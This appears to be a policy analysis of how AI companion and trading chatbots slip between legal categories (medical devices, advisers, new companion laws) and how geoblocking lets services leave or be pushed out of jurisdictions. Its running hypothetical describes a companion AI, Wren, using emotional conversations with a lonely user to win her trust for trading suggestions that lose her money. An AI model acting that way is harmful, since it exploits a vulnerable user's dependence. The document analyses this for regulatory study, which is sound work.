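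Applying the other categories to Wren produces every kind of gap. If Ruth lived in Britain, the Online Safety Act would not cover her conversations. If Wren taught a daily coping skill to people with diagnosed anxiety, the FDA might consider that function a device and still not enforce its device rules. California's crisis protocol does not help Ruth because she never mentions suicide. If Wren bought contracts on football games, the CFTC and several states would claim authority over the trades.

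The harm to Ruth comes from combining conversations about her mood with a trading suggestion. The conversations made her trust the suggestion, and the losses then worsened her mood. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) describes the same problem for companion platforms that do no trading. These platforms affect mental health and encourage dependence like that of social media, but they aren't medical devices and aren't regulated as social media. Officials often treat them as low-risk wellness apps.

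### Regulatory arbitrage

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging or describing a service so that it falls under lighter rules without changing much of what it does. Bennett Moses distinguishes deliberate mismatches with the law from unintended ones. A lawyer who finds a tax loophole changes a client's conduct to escape the tax, whereas the inventors of railways and in vitro fertilization were not trying to escape any rules, even though their inventions fitted existing law badly. Companion apps may involve both kinds of mismatch, because the technology was new and the descriptions of it are carefully worded.

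Law firms openly advise on that wording. Loeb & Loeb's *Navigating FDA and FTC Regulation of Consumer Health and Wellness Devices* (2024) explains that a claim to "take vital signs" may bring a product under FDA rules while a claim to "track vital signs" may not, depending on the device's features. Simon, Shachar and Cohen (2022) call the practice "skating the line" and describe how companies use the wellness policy to develop products near the boundary.

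Companies often use disclaimers to deny the exact element that would put a service in a legal category. OpenAI does this in its disclaimer for ChatGPT Health, as do brokerage platforms in their terms for outside trading agents, and Wren's terms list three categories by name.

Companion apps use softer language that comes close to a health claim. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the five most widely used companion apps they could identify. The developers promise to improve mental well-being (Replika), provide "solace" (Paradot) and deepen relationships (Nomi). None of these phrases names an illness, but Replika asks new users about their mental health in its sign-up survey. The researchers also recorded every screen of each app in a scripted walk-through and counted 87 instances of misleading, hidden or delayed information.

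Research shows that users depart from the labels too. Rauh and colleagues cite a global survey from June 2025 in which 70.5 per cent of respondents had used AI for emotional support, which probably includes a lot of occasional use. They also cite the Common Sense Media survey, in which as many as one in three teenage users had taken an important matter to an AI companion instead of a person. These findings agree with what Data & Society told the FDA about general chatbots.

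This evidence shows a mismatch between label and use, but not why it exists. A company may call its product a friend because most customers want a friend. Stronger evidence of arbitrage would be a company rewriting its description after a new rule without changing the product, or internal documents like those the FDA used against cigarette makers.

Some companies go further and try to change the law. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) uses its title term for businesses that make changing the law a significant part of their plan, such as Uber, Airbnb, Tesla and the fantasy sports company DraftKings. Typical tactics are to operate in a legal grey area, become "too big to ban" and mobilize users for political support. Kalshi fits the description well. Companion companies could mobilize users very effectively, because people who are distressed when a platform removes their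 companion would have a strong personal reason to oppose a ban.

### The case for lighter categories

Lighter rules also let useful services reach people sooner. In RAPS's *Experts question need for more regulatory scrutiny of digital wellness devices*, Gregory Curfman, executive editor of the medical journal *JAMA*, defends the American approach to wellness products as a "meaningful but limited framework." He points out that the FDA has to follow current law, under which low-risk wellness software is not a device. But he expects AI to blur the boundary and to require careful adjustments.

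There is also a practical argument against heavier device rules. Many people cannot get timely mental health care because of staff shortages, waiting lists, cost and stigma. A companion that helps a lonely person through the evening has some value, and a long clinical review could keep it off the market. *AI Companions for Mental Health* (Gennari and Palmieri, 2026), which argues for stricter classification, mentions Woebot, a mental health chatbot that underwent clinical validation. Its makers shut it down in 2025. If developers who run trials disappear while those who avoid health claims thrive, these rules could leave users with fewer tested products.

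Someone still has to find out whether the lightly regulated product works. According to the FDA's guidance, falling under the wellness policy does not show that a product is safe or effective, and *Digital health tools and point solutions* notes that the buyer often has to check. An employer or insurer may be able to do that, but Ruth cannot.

Crootof and Ard also argue that if a service may launch freely, the people it harms have to organize and demand rules, whereas under a cautious approach the company has to make the case for permission. Companies are few and well funded, while the people harmed are usually scattered. Bereaved parents have organized despite this in several states. Adults who spend too many evenings with a companion app have not, and many may not consider themselves harmed.

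### Stretching an existing category

Gennari and Palmieri argue for extending the medical device category, in four steps:

1. Device law exists so that products capable of affecting health undergo checks in proportion to their risk.
2. Some companions do much of what a counsellor does, because they respond to distress with tailored advice over a long period.
3. In doubtful cases, both the EU and the United States let the maker's stated purpose decide, so a maker can avoid the checks by calling the product a friend.
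4. Officials should therefore also consider what the product does, how people will foreseeably use it and what risks follow.

The maker's stated purpose would remain one factor. They propose five indicators for deciding when a companion deserves scrutiny as a health product: tailored responses to distress, techniques similar to counselling, adaptation to the user over time, foreseeable reliance in place of professional care, and vulnerable users. No single indicator is essential, but a combination would create a presumption. Wren shows all five in its conversations with Ruth.

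The main advantage of stretching an old category is speed. The FDA already has staff, powers and a procedure for warning letters, and could start with one company, as it did with Whoop. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) favours stretching older law for other reasons, arguing that new technology statutes protect established companies and suppress experiments, and that the general tools of judge-made law can already handle most problems. But judge-made law mostly applies after somebody has been hurt, so it does less to fill a gap in supervision.

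The third step somewhat overstates the American position, because the FDA counted Whoop's design and its customers' behaviour against it. The second step is weaker, because a friend can also offer tailored reassurance for years, and people often rely on friends in place of professional care. The widower's general assistant would also show most of the five indicators. Gennari and Palmieri accept that companions without a medical function should stay outside device law, but their indicators do not sharply separate those companions from the ones with a medical function.

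Courts may also refuse to stretch an old category. The Supreme Court would not let the FDA treat cigarettes as devices, partly because of what that classification would have required, and since *Loper Bright* the agency cannot count on courts to defer to its reading of the law. In Europe, the Medical Devices Regulation defines a product's purpose by its maker's own materials. Gennari and Palmieri hope that a national judge will refer an unclear case to the EU's Court of Justice, which would have to read that definition very broadly to cover companions. They note that a companion classified as a device would fall into the highest risk class if its maker could not rule out a user's death.

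Stretching an old category may produce bad results even if a court accepts it. Crootof and Ard recall that treaties of 1930 and 1936 held submarines to the rules for surface warships, which required them to see to the safety of a merchant ship's passengers and crew before sinking it. Submarines had no room for passengers, and navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War. Medical device law could fit AI companions almost as badly. A clinical trial measures the effect on an illness, but a companion's user may have no illness, and the main harm may be dependence.

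Under the EU's AI Act, the rules for AI companions could depend heavily on which analogy officials pick. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes two readings. Companions might count as systems that recognize emotions from biometric data, which would make them high-risk, or as general-purpose AI models, which would carry fewer duties. The first reading is strained for a text-only chatbot, since the Act's drafters were mainly concerned with sorting people by their faces and other bodily data.

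### Writing a new category

Crootof and Ard explain the choice with a classroom example from the law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez. One set of rules governs houses and another governs boats when somebody invents the houseboat. If lawyers ask whether it is more like a house or a boat, they will probably extend one set of rules. If they ask whether any existing rules were meant for it, they will probably call for new ones. Both questions are fair, so each side tends to ask the one that leads to the outcome it wants.

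Supporters of a new category have to show that the older ones miss a real harm, that lawmakers can describe the services that cause it, and that the description will stay accurate for some years. The first is fairly easy to show for companion chatbots. Wren's maker could obey the FDA, the SEC and Ofcom and still encourage Ruth to depend on the chatbot.

The description causes more trouble. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 did not cover recordings on a computer's hard drive, because its drafters didn't expect people to play music on computers. Within about six years of its passage, there were digital music players that the Act did not cover because they copied songs from hard drives. New York adopted a second, much broader definition of an AI companion within a year of its first.

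Companies can also redesign their services to fall outside a new definition, or avoid learning the facts that would bring them under it. Gennari and Palmieri observe that several of SB 243's strongest protections apply only when the company knows that a user is a minor, which gives it a reason not to find out. Adam's Law should reduce that problem by relying on age signals. Lobbying is another risk. In 2013, after an intensive industry campaign, California created a category for ride-hailing companies and gave them fewer duties than taxis.

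Defenders of narrow categories reply that a category's short life can be useful. Crootof and Ard cite the law professor Paul Ohm, who argues that a rule about one technology expires naturally when people move to another, so lawmakers have to reconsider the issue. That benefit depends on lawmakers actually doing so. Letting an agency update the category can help, as when Congress allowed the FDA to add other tobacco products to the new category. Bennett Moses doubts that any style of drafting can keep a statute current, and thinks agencies, courts and law reform bodies have to share the work.

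Even a legal category that is kept up to date may not cover services that combine functions. A legislature could write a law for AI companions that also trade, but the next service might combine companionship with medication reminders or gambling.

### Attaching duties to conduct or risk

The remaining remedy leaves the label aside. Financial regulators express the idea as "same activity, same risk, same rules", and in 2023 the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, adopted a version of it for crypto assets. The argument has three steps:

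1. Legal duties exist to reduce risks to people.
2. The risk depends on what a service does, whatever its name and whether a person or a machine does it.
3. Services that do the same thing should therefore have the same duties.

The Bennett School applies this to companions. It argues that the developers of an AI that offers therapy should meet the licensing rules for human therapists, and that an AI that interacts emotionally with children should be subject to a caregiver's duty of care.

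The principle works well for Wren's trades. A human adviser who befriended a lonely client and moved her savings into three small companies would be in serious trouble, and Wren's maker should be too. It works badly for the friendship. The law imposes almost no duties on human friends, so applying the same rules would leave the newest risk almost unregulated. Human friends also don't collect a monthly fee, remember every conversation or talk to a million people at once.

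The second step can also fail, because the same activity can carry different risks when a machine performs it. Truck drivers must take breaks because people get tired, so the rule would make no sense for a self-driving truck. An AI adviser doesn't get tired either, but one error in its model could affect every client on the same day.

Hong Wu, a legal scholar at Oxford, proposes a duty designed for the friendship itself. Legal Theory Blog's *Wu on the Duty of Care for Companion AI* (2026) reproduces the abstract of the article, *The Duty-of-Care Dilemma of Companion AI in Mental Health*. Wu distinguishes four legal types of companion AI, only one of which is a medical device, and finds three mismatches in EU law:

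- The law protects individual rights, while the harm arises within a relationship.
- The law treats vulnerability as a fixed trait, while users of companions can become vulnerable over time.
- The law regulates products, while a companion needs continuing oversight of the care it gives.

Wu concludes that companions create a "relational duty of care" when a user is in serious need, rather than a doctor's traditional duty of care. Several companies may share this duty, but the operator of the application has the main responsibility. So Wren's maker would owe Ruth a duty once her need became serious, and the supplier of the underlying model would owe less. Wu would not write a separate statute, but would have judges and officials read the duty into EU fundamental rights law and the broadly worded safety standards in existing product laws.

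The law professor Clare Huntington makes a related proposal in Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*. Huntington would adapt principles of vulnerability, duty and care from family law without applying all of that law. Both proposals address what happened to Ruth better than a disclosure rule does.

Their weakness is vagueness. An operator can respond to serious need only if it detects that need, which means analysing intimate conversations closely. Operators would also find it hard to know in advance how much care is enough, so judges would often decide afterwards. Crootof and Ard warn that broad rules shift power from legislators to whoever interprets them, sometimes with odd results. Airbnb, for example, has used Section 230, which Congress wrote to promote online speech, to challenge limits on short-term rentals.

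Conduct rules can be more precise than this. Rwanda sets a safety level for drones, such as stopping within a certain number of seconds, and lets companies decide how to reach it. A regulator could similarly set a minimum for how often an AI companion responds properly in tests with simulated users in crisis. Measuring users' dependence on a companion would be much harder. Someone would also have to run the tests, and no existing American agency supervises both how a service affects users' moods and how it trades.

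### What evidence would favour one remedy

Wren's trading probably needs no new law in the United States, because the adviser category fits it. The SEC could remove most of the doubt by stating when the maker of a trading agent must register. The choice between stretching an old category and writing a new one matters more for Wren's companionship, and several kinds of evidence would help decide it.

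Clinical trials would test the case for stretching device law to cover companion apps. If the apps clearly relieved or worsened depression, the FDA would have a strong argument that makers who knew this were selling something that treats or affects a disease. If the apps left symptoms unchanged but made people more dependent, device reviewers would be measuring the wrong outcome.

Experiments that remove one feature at a time, such as memory, unprompted messages or expressions of affection, would test the case for a new category. If removing one or two features eliminated most of the harm, legislators could name those features in a definition. If the harm also occurred with general assistants that have none of these features, the boundary of a companion category would be arbitrary, and rules on conduct would be better.

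The new state laws will provide some data. Once S9051B takes effect in New York, researchers could check whether companies change their products there or only how they describe them. California's annual reports on crisis referrals will be harder to interpret. A rise could mean that more users are in crisis or that companies are getting better at detecting them, so researchers would also need to know what happened to the users afterwards.

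## Geoblocking: leaving a jurisdiction's rules, or being made to

A company that does not want to change its chatbot for New York can stop serving people there. Geoblocking means refusing or limiting a service according to the user's location. It lets a company avoid a legal category without disputing its definition. Regulators and courts sometimes force companies to do it. Whether it works depends on how accurately the company can locate users and on what the law counts as serving them.

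### How a service works out where someone is

Most services locate users by IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet. Internet providers hold these numbers in batches, and commercial databases match each batch to a place. The check takes a fraction of a second and requires nothing from the user. A virtual private network (VPN) defeats it by sending the user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so that the website receives the server's address instead. Some companies also refuse addresses known to belong to VPN servers. This stops some evaders but also some lawful customers, since many people use VPNs for privacy or work.

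| Method | What it shows | Who gets through | Whom it wrongly refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | Where the connection seems to enter the internet | VPN users | People whose phone or office network connects through another state |
| Device location (satellites, Wi-Fi, phone masts) | Where the device is | People who feed it false coordinates | People close to a border, or who won't share their location |
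| Identity and payment checks | Where the customer lives or banks | Residents using someone else's details | Recent movers and people without the right documents |
| App store region | The country of the store account | People with a second account, or who already have the app | Foreigners who never changed their account |

American sportsbooks use device location because a state licence covers only bets placed inside the state. Before New York legalized online betting in January 2022, New Yorkers crossed the George Washington Bridge to bet from New Jersey, which required them to be in the state but not to live there. An identity check based on home address would have excluded them, so a company must know whether a law protects a state's residents or covers everyone inside its borders. App stores are little help with state laws because they sort accounts by country.

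### Leaving to avoid a law

Since 2023, 25 American states have required pornography websites to check that visitors are adults. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) describes how Pornhub, the largest such site, responded by blocking all visitors in most of those states. Pornhub stayed open in Louisiana, where an outside company checks ages, and in Ohio, where it argues that the law's wording does not cover it. It therefore left most of the states where it accepted the legal category and stayed in the one where it disputed it. XVideos and XNXX, the next two largest sites, belong to a Czech company and ignored the laws, relying on the difficulty of enforcing them abroad.

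Ash, an AI therapy app from Slingshot AI, left Illinois after the state banned AI therapy in 2025. Slingshot showed people who tried to sign up there a message urging them to write to their legislators, and complained that the law had banned apps like Ash while leaving general chatbots alone. The complaint has some merit, because the ban probably does not cover general assistants that people confide in, and these remained available in Illinois after Ash left.

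### Blocks that take a service outside a law's scope

Pornhub and Ash withdrew from places whose laws they did not want to follow. Some laws cover only services that people in the country can use, so a block also changes the service's legal status. Britain's Online Safety Act, the clearest example, applies to a foreign service only if it has "links with the UK". Ofcom's *Protecting people in the UK from illegal online content* (2025) explains that a service has such links if it has a significant number of British users, if Britain is a target market, or if people in Britain can use it and it poses a material risk of significant harm to them. An effective block should eventually remove all of these links.

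If a service would rather block British users than protect them, Ofcom says, "That is their choice." But it expects the service to maintain the block consistently and not to promote ways around it, for example by linking to a VPN.

In 2025 Ofcom opened investigations into seven file-sharing services over child sexual abuse images. Four of them, Krakenfiles, Nippydrive, Nippyshare and Nippyspace, blocked British users. On 13 October Ofcom (2025) closed those four cases without finding that the services had complied, and kept the right to reopen them. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) described the blocks as an attempt to leave the Act's scope instead of adopting its safety measures. Two other services, 1Fichier and Gofile, avoided an investigation by installing software that recognizes known abuse images, which, unlike the blocks, also protects people outside Britain.

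A harder case was Ofcom's first investigation under the Act. It opened on 9 April 2025 and concerned an American-based discussion forum about suicide that a British charity has linked to more than 130 deaths in the country. The provider said that British law did not apply to it. The block then went wrong several times, as Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* (2025) and its later announcements record:

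1. On 1 July 2025 the forum refused British IP addresses at two web addresses that carried the same content. Its landing page told British visitors how to get around the block, until Ofcom objected.
2. On 4 November the charity Samaritans gave Ofcom evidence of a mirror site, a third copy under another domain name, that was open to anyone in Britain. Ofcom (2025) confirmed this, and the provider took the copy offline.
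3. Ofcom also found that people in Britain who already had accounts could still log in without a VPN. On 13 May 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined the provider £950,000 and began preparing to ask a court to make internet providers block the forum.
4. The provider then closed the login route. On 20 July Ofcom announced that it had no legal route left.

In May, Ofcom held that the forum still had links with the UK because registered users could reach it "without using a virtual private network". By July, the remaining British visitors were mostly VPN users, plus a very small number who still got in for technical reasons that did not seem to be the provider's doing, and Ofcom treated the block as sufficient. A block that VPN users can get around may therefore satisfy the law.

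A court can order internet providers to block a site only while the site is breaking the Act, and an unpaid fine does not count as a breach. Ofcom considered asking for an order that would take effect automatically if the forum dropped its block, but the Act provides no way to make one. So the forum kept its illegal material online for the rest of the world and avoided a court-ordered block in Britain. Campaigners condemned the outcome (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK watchdog's online suicide forum enforcement hits jurisdictional limits*), and Ofcom has asked the government to consider strengthening its powers.

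### Blocks that regulators and courts impose

Authorities usually forbid a company to serve people in a certain place, and the company has to find a way to comply. They rarely order a geoblock explicitly.

Polymarket, a prediction market that takes payment in cryptocurrency, is the longest-running example. In January 2022 the CFTC (2022) settled charges that the company, then based in New York, had sold event contracts without running an approved exchange. Polymarket paid $1.4 million and agreed to wind down the markets that broke the rules. The Block's *Crypto prediction market platform Polymarket settles with CFTC for $1.4 million* quotes the order's finding that the products "are swaps". The order gave the company until 14 January to stop offering trading that did not comply with federal law. Polymarket kept its main exchange running offshore and blocked American IP addresses.

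Kalshi has fought similar demands from Nevada and New Jersey, whose orders would require it to identify and exclude anyone in those states. Kalshi argued that it could not, because federal rules require an approved exchange to give traders impartial access. The states could respond that sportsbooks routinely check their customers' locations. In March 2026, a Nevada state judge temporarily barred Kalshi from offering sports contracts there, months before the Ninth Circuit ruled for the state.

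On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company that makes the companion app Replika, to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. A chatbot cannot hold a conversation without processing what the user writes, so the order amounted to a ban. The Garante objected that the app did not check ages, that its replies could harm children and emotionally fragile people, and that Luka had no valid legal basis for using children's data. Luka blocked users in Italy. The Garante suspended the order that June, on condition that Luka made changes.

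The case continued after the block. In April 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million, largely for failures that predated the order, and opened a second inquiry into how Luka had trained its model. Officials never needed to decide whether Replika was a medical device, a therapist or a friend.

### Limits on a single feature

A company can also keep its service running in a country and switch off one part of it. In January 2026, after people used Grok to undress real people in photographs, X announced that it would geoblock the creation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing through Grok on X, "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Users elsewhere could still create such images, though X said it had also stopped the Grok account from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothes in any country.

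This kind of limit makes the company judge each country's law for itself. The block also depends on where the user is, although the harm falls on the person in the picture. A user in a country without such a law could still ask for an image of a woman in Manchester, and her neighbours could see it once someone posted it.

Limiting features by location suits the new companion laws better. A company could turn off flattery and long-term memory for users in New York and leave them on in Ohio. A child using a companion in New York is both the user and the person the law protects, so the location check at least applies to the right person.

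### Site blocking and the EU's trade rules

Site blocking is a separate measure in which a country's internet providers refuse to connect their customers to a website. It does not require the website owner's cooperation or knowledge. Several countries blocked Polymarket this way in 2026. France's gambling authority ordered a block in July (Chen 2026, *France doubles down on restricting access to Polymarket*). South Korea followed in August, and Denmark put Polymarket on a list of 98 unlicensed gambling sites that telecommunications companies must block (Dawson 2026, *Danish gambling regulator adds Polymarket to iGaming blacklist*). Lithuania blocked it in September (Mamudi 2026, *Polymarket blocked in Lithuania*).

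Polymarket had already stopped French users from trading in late 2024, when the French authority began looking into it, but this evidently did not satisfy officials. These countries call the contracts unlicensed gambling and the CFTC's order called them swaps, but a blocked customer loses access under either label.

Users can get around site blocks with a VPN, as they can with geoblocks, and a blocked site can move to a new domain name. Site blocks can also cut off unrelated websites that share an IP address with the target, as blocks on pirated football streams did in Spain in 2025.

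The European Union also restricts geo-blocking through a 2018 regulation, which stops traders from turning away customers from other member states because of their nationality or residence. A German online shop may not bar Italians from its website, though it need not deliver to Italy. The aim is a single market in which companies cannot stop customers from buying at another country's prices. The regulation allows blocking that the law requires, and it leaves out financial services, health care, gambling and audiovisual services. It therefore does not cover a trading app that excludes Italians, but it might cover a French companion app that refused Belgians for commercial reasons.

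### How well blocks work

The best measurements come from Pornhub's exits. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) used Google Trends, which shows how popular a search is in each state. The study compared states with new laws to a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other states whose earlier searches had followed the same pattern, and treated the gap that opened afterwards as the law's effect. Three months after the laws, searches for Pornhub were 51 per cent lower than expected, while searches for its main non-compliant rival were 48.1 per cent higher and searches for VPNs 23.6 per cent higher. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, and rerunning the analysis with different reasonable choices produced 3,200 estimates with similar results.

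George Ford of the Phoenix Center, a think tank that doubts the laws are constitutional, also studied search behaviour and concluded that people easily get around them.

Part of the fall in Pornhub searches may come from people who still visited the site, though, because searches don't measure visits and Google locates people by IP address. Someone in Texas who switches on a VPN seems to have left the state. The laws are also not the same as the block, since Pornhub complied with Louisiana's law and stayed open there.

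Brown and colleagues could see through the VPNs. They used browsing records from about 550,000 American internet users who had let the measurement company Comscore install tracking software on their computers or phones. Comscore knows where its panellists live, so it records a visit under the right state whatever server the traffic passes through. The researchers compared states where access had closed with states where it had not, from 2022 to 2024. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the top adult sites before the restrictions:

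- about 50 were on sites that never restricted access;
- 30 continued on the restricted sites through VPNs;
- 10 moved to sites that had not complied;
- 10 stopped.

Three fifths of the time spent on the restricted sites therefore remained after the block, and total viewing fell by only about a tenth. The panel is made up of adults, mostly on desktop computers, and the software does not record private browsing, so the exact figures might differ for other people. The product also has many free substitutes and highly motivated users, so a block on a little-known app would probably stop a larger share of use.

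OpenAI blocked ChatGPT, a general chatbot, in Italy for four weeks in the spring of 2023 after the same data protection authority intervened. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of programmers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe on the coding site GitHub. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Interest in tools for getting around blocks rose, which probably explains some of the recovery.

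The estimates for Polymarket are much weaker. A June 2026 brief by Crane & Zeng Consulting attributed nearly $17 billion of the platform's $55.6 billion yearly trading volume, about 30 per cent, to Americans, as Finance Magnates' *The CFTC’s New Rulebook Doesn’t Reach a $34 Billion Offshore Prediction Market* reports. The consultants could not identify anyone's location, so they inferred it from the share of betting on particular sports and the hours at which people traded. This method could have counted some Canadians as Americans, because they share the time zones and many of the sports. The trade group that commissioned the brief also counts Kalshi, Polymarket's rival, among its members. The total volume is also too high, since researchers at Columbia University found that people quickly buying and selling the same contracts accounted for a quarter of Polymarket's trading on average over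 three years, according to Fortune (2025).

The data company Allium used the public record of cryptocurrency payments to link Polymarket traders to countries, but could do so for only about 6 per cent of them. Among those, Denk and Shehdula found in *US-linked wallets are the biggest political crowd on Polymarket despite being geoblocked*, Americans were the largest national group in the political markets. Allium puts their bets at about $571 million. Americans may be easier to identify than other traders, and some of those identified may live abroad.

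Both estimates make it very likely that many Americans get past Polymarket's block, but they don't show how many it stops, because nobody knows how many would trade without it. Brown and colleagues have that comparison for Pornhub, so their result is more useful.

### The case for geoblocking

Geoblocking lets jurisdictions keep different laws. Illinois can ban AI therapy while Utah permits it, and a company can obey both by checking where its users are. Without those checks, it would have to either follow the strictest law everywhere, which would let one legislature decide for the rest, or ignore the laws it disliked. Ofcom relies on this principle when it says the Online Safety Act does not cover a service's users in other countries.

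The other advantage is speed. The suicide forum put up its first block less than three months after Ofcom opened its investigation, and the fine came more than ten months after that. The block was faulty, but it kept out visitors who had no account or VPN and did not know about the mirror site.

A block can also have an effect when a fine cannot. In October 2026 Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a committee of MPs that companies had paid only two of the eleven fines under the Act since March 2025. Four of the sites had blocked British users and three were still running unchanged, according to a report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). Dawes accepted that Ofcom may never recover some of the money if foreign courts get in the way.

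That remark concerned, among others, 4chan, an American message board that refuses to pay Ofcom's fine. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, by 4chan's lawyer, Byrne (2026), treats the remark as a surrender. Byrne is arguing for a client, but the practical point is sound. 4chan says it has no operations outside the United States, so Ofcom would need an American court to enforce the fine, and a federal judge in Washington has noted that 4chan could then seek the protection of American law. Two bills in Congress would go further and let Americans sue foreign regulators over such orders. If regulators cannot enforce fines abroad, they may have to settle for blocking the service.

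The weakness in this argument is that a company beyond the reach of fines also has little reason to geoblock users, as the three unchanged sites show. Site blocking is the only option left in those cases.

### The case against, and some replies

The most common objection is that users can get around blocks. *UK online safety watchdog's pragmatic enforcement stance leaves room for doubt* (Figueiredo, 2025) reports that critics of the four file-sharing closures say this is easy, and the Pornhub figures support them. Defenders can reply that a block still protects people who would have come across the material by accident, and that a law need not stop everyone to be worth having. This reply is good for pornography but poor for the suicide forum, because the people most at risk there may also be the most determined to get in.

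Blocks may also send people somewhere worse. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, warns in *Online safety laws could backfire in major ways* that restrictions can lead to riskier behaviour. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by file-sharing and file-storage services* (2025, since updated) describes a similar case, in which two services under investigation were redirecting users to Pixeldrain, another file-sharing site whose protections also worried Ofcom. Pixeldrain then installed software to detect abuse images, but only because Ofcom noticed the problem. However, Brown and colleagues found no meaningful move to obscure adult sites outside the top 25. People went to large, familiar sites that had ignored the law, so enforcing it against those sites would answer much of this objection.

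Geoblocking cuts off some people the law never meant to affect, such as the adults shut out by Pornhub's block. Illinois residents who found Ash helpful lost it, whether or not a clinician would have judged it safe. Losing a companion app could be painful for users, who may have talked to the same character every night for a year. Regulators could soften the loss by requiring notice and a way to save conversations, though an urgent order to protect children leaves little time for either.

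The objection about small sites is the hardest to answer. Civitai, a site where people share AI image models, blocked British users in July 2025 because it could not afford to comply with the Online Safety Act. Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and age checks over millions of customers, so a country with demanding rules may end up with fewer services, and mostly big ones. Ofcom's guide for small services does more to clarify the rules than to reduce the cost of compliance. But size is a bad measure of danger, since a small file-sharing site can do more harm than a large, careful platform. Losing access to Krakenfiles is easier to justify than losing access to Civitai, and losing access to a hobby forum is harder to justify than either.

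### When a block ends a classification dispute

The dispute is over in practice for the four file-sharing services. The Act does not apply to them while the blocks hold, the companies show no sign of wanting to return, and Ofcom has better uses for its staff. No one has decided whether the services broke their duties, and a decision is no longer needed.

A company that blocks users in a country can still be penalised for what it did there earlier. Imgur, an image-hosting site, withdrew from Britain in September 2025 while the data protection regulator was preparing to fine its owner over its handling of children's data. The regulator said that leaving the country did not remove responsibility for earlier breaches, and it fined the owner in February 2026. Luka's withdrawal from Italy did not remove its responsibility for earlier breaches either. A company that leaves after an investigation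 has begun can limit the period it must answer for, but it still has to argue about how the law applies to that period.

Leaving a jurisdiction does not settle which category a service belongs to, so the question comes up again if the company returns. Polymarket left the American market under a settlement, and no court tested whether its contracts were swaps. In 2025 it bought an exchange that already had the CFTC's approval and used it to serve Americans again, separately from the offshore site. By then it needed its contracts to be classed as swaps, the classification that had led to its earlier penalty, because the states were calling the same contracts bets. Nevada soon took it to court as well.

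When a company leaves a jurisdiction, other companies can be worse off because they lose a possible test case. Kalshi refused to leave, and four federal appeals courts have now ruled on what a sports contract is. No court has ruled on what counts as therapy under the Illinois law, which Ash avoided by leaving the state, so the next developer has to guess. Companies whose products are the most legally doubtful have the strongest reason to leave early, which may keep the hardest cases out of court.

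Leaving a jurisdiction also frees a company only from that jurisdiction's rules. Wren's maker could block Illinois to avoid the state's therapy law, but it would have to leave the United States to avoid the FDA or the SEC. Geoblocking is therefore most useful against state laws on therapy, companions and gambling, and a company can give up Illinois much more easily than California and New York together.

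A company that blocks a state's users may still have to defend how its product is classified there. Suppose Wren's maker blocks Illinois IP addresses, and a subscriber in Chicago uses a VPN to keep talking to Wren about her low mood. Under Ofcom's approach to the forum, the company would probably have done enough, provided it did not suggest the VPN. Illinois has no such policy. The company also charges her card every month, and the card has a Chicago billing address. A state official could argue that the company knew where she was and was still offering her therapy. The company would then have to argue over whether Wren provides therapy, the dispute it had blocked Illinois users to avoid.
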